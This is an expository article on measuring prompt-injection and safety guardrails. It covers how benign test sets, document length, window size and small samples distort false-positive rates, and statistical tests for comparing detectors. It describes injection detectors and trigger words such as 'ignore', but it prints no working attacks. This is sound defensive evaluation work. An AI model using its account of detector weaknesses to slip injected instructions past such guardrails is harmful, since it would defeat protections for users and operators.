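A guardrail's true negative rate depends on the benign prompts used to test it. Changing those prompts can shift the rate as much as changing the threshold would, and can change which guardrail ranks first. Chance also affects the rate, because many test sets contain only a few hundred benign prompts, where a false-positive rate of 1% means only three or four false positives.

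### One detector, four true negative rates

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure how injection detectors classify different kinds of benign text. Its main part has 35,000 prompts, about half of them injections, divided into training, validation and test sets. All paraphrases of a prompt are in the same set, so a detector can't score well on the test set by recognising reworded training examples.

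Separate stress sets contain disguised attacks, text from specialised fields, reformatted prompts and 1,472 hard benign prompts. The hard benign prompts discuss subjects such as security, system prompts or how models behave. Shire and Kim selected 872 by topic from public collections of chatbot requests ("external") and wrote the other 600 themselves ("curated").

They trained three detectors, each five times from different random starting points. The strongest, based on DeBERTa, has an average F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test set. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives these results:

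| Benign prompts | False-positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test prompts | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Hard benign, external | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| Hard benign, curated | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| Hard benign, reformatted (for example as JSON) | 81.1% | 18.9% |

The threshold is the same in every row, but the benign prompts score higher further down the table. This lowers the detector's measured ability as well as its true negative rate. Combining its recall of about 99% on ordinary attacks with each false-positive rate gives a d′ of about 4.5 for the ordinary benign prompts and 2.7 for the external ones.

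Even the 31.4% flag rate depends on the mix of sources. The detector flags 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% of those from OpenAssistant and 5% of those from Dolly. LMSYS-Chat-1M supplies about three quarters of the external set. With equal numbers of prompts from each source, the overall rate would be 20%.

Changing the benign prompts can also reverse a ranking. ProtectAI v2 flags 8.3% of the external benign prompts and Llama Guard 3-1B flags 23.7%. On the curated benign prompts, ProtectAI v2 flags 41.0% and Llama Guard flags 9.7%. The 95% intervals are far apart on both sets, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. ProtectAI v2 also catches 86% of the ordinary attacks, compared with 42% for Llama Guard, so its point dominates Llama Guard's with the external prompts, but neither point dominates with the curated ones.

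### Why a new threshold or rescaled scores don't help

Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps to find one with an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the external hard benign prompts. None of their three detectors met both targets in any training run. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, DeBERTa's lowest false-positive rate averaged 22.6%. On this test set, an F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of at least 90%, so an operator could get fewer false alarms only by missing more than about one attack in ten.

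Moderate changes to the threshold make little difference because few prompts have intermediate scores. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 63% of the hard benign prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, divides every logit by the same number, which was about 2 for DeBERTa. This roughly halved the average gap between the detector's confidence and its accuracy, but the false-positive rate on all the hard benign prompts stayed at 38.25%. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and dividing a logit by 2 doesn't change its sign, so no prompt crosses the 0.5 threshold.

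Other rescalings can move prompts across 0.5, but one that keeps the scores in the same order has the same effect as changing the threshold. If it lowers a benign prompt from 0.95 to below 0.5, every attack that scored less than 0.95 also ends up below 0.5.

Retraining can change the order of the scores, but the benefit may not carry over to other prompts. Shire and Kim added 419 hard benign prompts, similar to the curated ones, to the training data. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the curated set fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the external set it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%, so a vendor who tested only on the curated prompts would overestimate the improvement.

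False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. At the threshold chosen on the validation set, DeBERTa's precision is 0.893 when 90% of traffic is benign, 0.431 when 99% is, and 0.070 when 99.9% is. These figures assume that all benign traffic resembles the ordinary test prompts. If one benign prompt in ten resembled the external hard benign prompts, precision with 99% benign traffic would fall from 0.431 to about 0.18.

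### Hard benign sets and the attacks that go with them

Researchers often use NotInject, which Li and Liu (2024) introduced in *InjecGuard*, to test prompt injection detectors for false alarms. Li and Liu compared word frequencies in injections and benign prompts to find words, such as "ignore", that are much more common in injections. A language model then wrote harmless sentences containing these words, and people checked the results. NotInject has 339 prompts, split equally among those with one, two and three of these words. In one example, a user asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code, and ProtectAI v2 flags the question. Each of the four open injection detectors that Li and Liu tested let through fewer than 60% of the prompts.

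XSTest contains safe prompts that sound dangerous, and unsafe ones for contrast. PHTest has only harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on both sets. WildGuard had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3 on XSTest (94.6 versus 88.4), but it let through fewer of the PHTest prompts (77% versus 95%). Because PHTest contains no harmful prompts, its results alone can't show whether WildGuard is worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or only stricter.

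NotInject contains no attacks, so testers have to measure recall on another data set. *CourtGuard* (2025) reports tests of a detector of the same name on NotInject and on 5,000 e-mails from LLMail-Inject, which contains only attacks. A detector that flagged every e-mail and let through every short question would get a perfect score on both sets without recognising any injections. The paper also reports tests on a set with both attacks and benign prompts, where this rule would be less likely to work.

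Trained detectors can learn this kind of shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on the internal activations of language models, using 18 data sets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A separate classifier could tell which data set a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so a detector could often label prompts from the single-class sets by recognizing their source. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 on new prompts from data sets used in training. When Fomin left out each data set in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Detectors also did worse on unfamiliar data sets that contained both classes, so single-class sets can't fully explain the drop.

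A recall and a true negative rate make a good pair only if the attacks and the benign prompts differ in little except the attack. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, came closer to this by collecting benign text from the same four categories as the attacks:

| Type of text | Malicious | Benign | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and issue reports | 84 | 806 | 9% |
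| E-mails and messages | 31 | 173 | 15% |
| Image captions | 298 | 226 | 57% |
| Other web page text | 578 | 1,502 | 28% |

Matching the categories removes the most obvious shortcut, but pooling them partly restores it. Because captions are malicious much more often than comments, a detector that scored all captions above all comments would gain some AUC on the pooled data but none within either category. Running the same task with and without a planted attack, as Liu's AgentDojo test did, gives the closest match.

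### Why longer documents cause more false alarms

Some detectors divide a long document into short windows, score each one, and flag the document if any window reaches the threshold. If each of N harmless windows has a probability p of causing a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the false-positive rate for the whole document is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that every window passes. With p = 0.01 and N = 402, the document's false-positive rate is about 98%.

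Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured the effect with DeFuse, their detector for injections that wait for a later trigger. DeFuse scores windows of 15 words, with a new window starting every five words. The threshold was 0.5 throughout. The last column gives the formula's prediction for a false-alarm rate of 2% per window.

| Words | Windows in a benign document | AUC | Measured false-positive rate | Predicted rate |
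|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.000 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 18 | 1.000 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 500 | 98 | 1.000 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 0.999 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 0.998 | 100% | over 99.9% |

The predictions are close, though we chose the 2% to fit the measurements. Neighbouring windows share ten words, so their errors can't be fully independent.

AUC stays almost constant because each row compares benign and attacked documents of the same length. DeFuse still ranks them well, but a fixed threshold becomes far too low as documents grow. Solving the formula for p gives the rate that each window may have if the document's rate is to be α:

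$$p = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N}$$

For a 1% rate on documents with 402 windows, p has to be about 0.0025%, or one false alarm in 40,000 windows.

A threshold set on short documents can therefore produce far more false positives on long ones. Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false positives on company e-mails. The false positive rate stayed between 3.6% and 8.5% on other kinds of text cut to 100 words, but at full length it rose to 46% on Wikipedia articles and 84% on government reports.

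The tester's choice of window size also affects the measured rates. *LongPIBench* (2026) found that most injection detectors missed more attacks and raised fewer false alarms when they received longer segments. Two testers using different window sizes could therefore publish different recall and true negative rates for the same detector, documents and threshold.

### What 339 benign prompts can show

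On NotInject, a false-positive rate of 1% means about three false alarms. The difference between a guardrail with three false alarms and one with none could easily arise by chance.

Lek and colleagues' guard, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 NotInject prompts. If its underlying false-positive rate on such prompts were p, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be (1 − p)^339. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.9%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate. A service that received 100,000 similar prompts a day could still have nearly 900 false alarms daily.

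If a guardrail makes no errors on a test, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without an error. With three false alarms among 339 prompts, the two-sided 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.6%.

These calculations treat the test prompts as independent random draws from the traffic of interest. NotInject's few hundred sentences, which one language model wrote around a list of trigger words, don't meet that condition for most services. LLaDA-Guard's developers trained it to recognise harmful content, so its result on NotInject doesn't show that it can tell injections from harmless prompts.

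For most other measures, testers can use the bootstrap to get an interval. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test prompts, with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They recalculate the measure on that sample and repeat both steps perhaps 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Shire and Kim report an interval from 28.8% to 34.2% for DeBERTa's false-positive rate of 31.4% on the external prompts.

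This interval reflects only the choice of prompts. Across the five training runs, the same rate had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, so it varied more with retraining than with resampling the prompts. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another needs to account for this variation, though a buyer of one finished detector can ignore it.

The bootstrap also fails for a guardrail that makes no errors on the test prompts. Every new sample has no errors either, so the interval for its error rate runs from 0% to 0%.

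### Testing two guardrails on the same prompts

Suppose guardrail X flags 20 of 339 benign prompts and guardrail Y flags 10. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on how many false alarms they share:

| | Flagged by both | Flagged only by X | Flagged only by Y | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same prompts | 9 | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Mostly different prompts | 1 | 19 | 9 | 0.09 |

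McNemar's test ignores the prompts on which both guardrails are right or both are wrong, because these don't separate them. If the two were equally accurate, each remaining prompt would be as likely to favour X as Y, like a fair coin toss. The p-values above are the chances of a split at least this uneven from 12 and 28 tosses. When there are many such prompts, testers can instead use

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

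where b and c are the numbers of prompts that only one of the guardrails gets right. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Two published false-positive rates don't contain enough information for the test, so readers need the verdict on each prompt. A guardrail with no false alarms and one with three have a p-value of 0.25, even though every prompt on which they differ favours the same one.

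Testers should also run the test separately on attacks and benign prompts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a detector based on the language model Mamba with Meta's Prompt Guard on 3,196 attacks and 100 benign prompts. Over all the prompts together, only Mamba was right on 59 and only Prompt Guard was right on 81. The test gives a p-value of 0.076, so it does not distinguish the two detectors.

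But Prompt Guard flagged all 100 benign prompts, while Mamba let 58 of them through. We can therefore split the counts:

| | Only Mamba right | Only Prompt Guard right |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | 58 | 0 |
| Attacks | 1 | 81 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference in either row, but the two differences nearly cancel in the total. If there were 500 benign prompts instead of 100, at the same rates, the pooled counts would be about 291 to 81 in Mamba's favour. Majhi and colleagues notice the problem and warn that the two detectors aren't interchangeable.

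The bootstrap also works for paired comparisons if every new sample uses the same prompts for both guardrails. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, reports bootstrap intervals for differences in accuracy. GPT 5.1 was 3.1 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a guardrail, but the margin of error was 6.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was 16.6 points ahead of GPT 5.1, with a margin of error of 5.9 points.

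Comparing many guardrails with one another makes some false findings likely. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guardrails, which makes 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two significant differences on average. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by 45, so that a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.1%.

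### Comparing AUCs

McNemar's test compares guardrails at the thresholds used in the evaluation, so it suits a buyer who can't change those thresholds. For detectors with adjustable thresholds, testers often compare AUCs with DeLong's test (1988).

For each attack, the tester finds the share of benign prompts that score below it, counting ties as half. The average of these shares is the AUC. The tester does this for both detectors and takes the difference between the two shares for each attack. For each benign prompt, the tester takes the same kind of difference, using the share of attacks that score above it. The standard error of the difference in AUC is then

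$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the differences among the n_A attacks and the n_B benign prompts. If the difference in AUC is more than 1.96 standard errors, it is significant at the 5% level. Comparing the detectors prompt by prompt cancels much of the variation that comes from some prompts being hard for both.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) calculates how many cases are needed to compare two detectors when each is tested on different cases. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, a tester needs 176 bad and 176 benign cases per detector for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.900. For AUCs of 0.900 and 0.925, the tester needs 960 of each. Running both detectors on the same cases usually reduces these numbers.

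When two guardrails' ROC curves cross, the one with the significantly higher AUC can still have lower recall at some false-positive rates. An operator who needs few false alarms can instead bootstrap the difference in recall at a fixed low false-positive rate. The operator has to find each guardrail's threshold again in every bootstrap sample, because otherwise the confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty in the thresholds.

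### Setting the threshold on separate data

If a tester sets a guardrail's threshold just above the fourth-highest score among NotInject's 339 prompts, three prompts reach it, a false-positive rate of 0.9%. On new prompts of the same kind, the expected rate is 4/340, or 1.2%, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.6%. When a ranking compares recall at a nominal 1% false-positive rate on so few benign prompts, one guardrail's true rate may be 0.5% and another's 2%.

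To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the tester would have to set the threshold above the scores of all 339 prompts. This may reduce recall a lot. A larger calibration set would allow a lower threshold.

Choosing the threshold on separate data lets the tester measure the resulting false-positive rate, but it doesn't remove this uncertainty. *SearchInject* (2026), a study of injections in search results, chose the threshold with the highest recall among those that flagged at most 0.5% of clean calibration documents, and the chosen threshold flagged 0.498%. The researchers fixed it before testing and warned that their method doesn't guarantee a rate below 0.5% on new samples.

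*IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector for AI-generated ideas in writing, uses a stricter rule and sets a threshold only if the expected number of false positives in the calibration data is at least 25. By that rule, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate needs 2,500 benign examples, and NotInject's 339 prompts could support a rate no lower than 7.4%. The paper also reports the measured false-positive rate on each test set.

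More calibration data won't help if it is the wrong kind, as with PIGuard's threshold on BIPIA and AgentDojo. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports the same problem with ProtectAI v2, which flagged a high share of benign documents at a threshold set for directly typed prompts.
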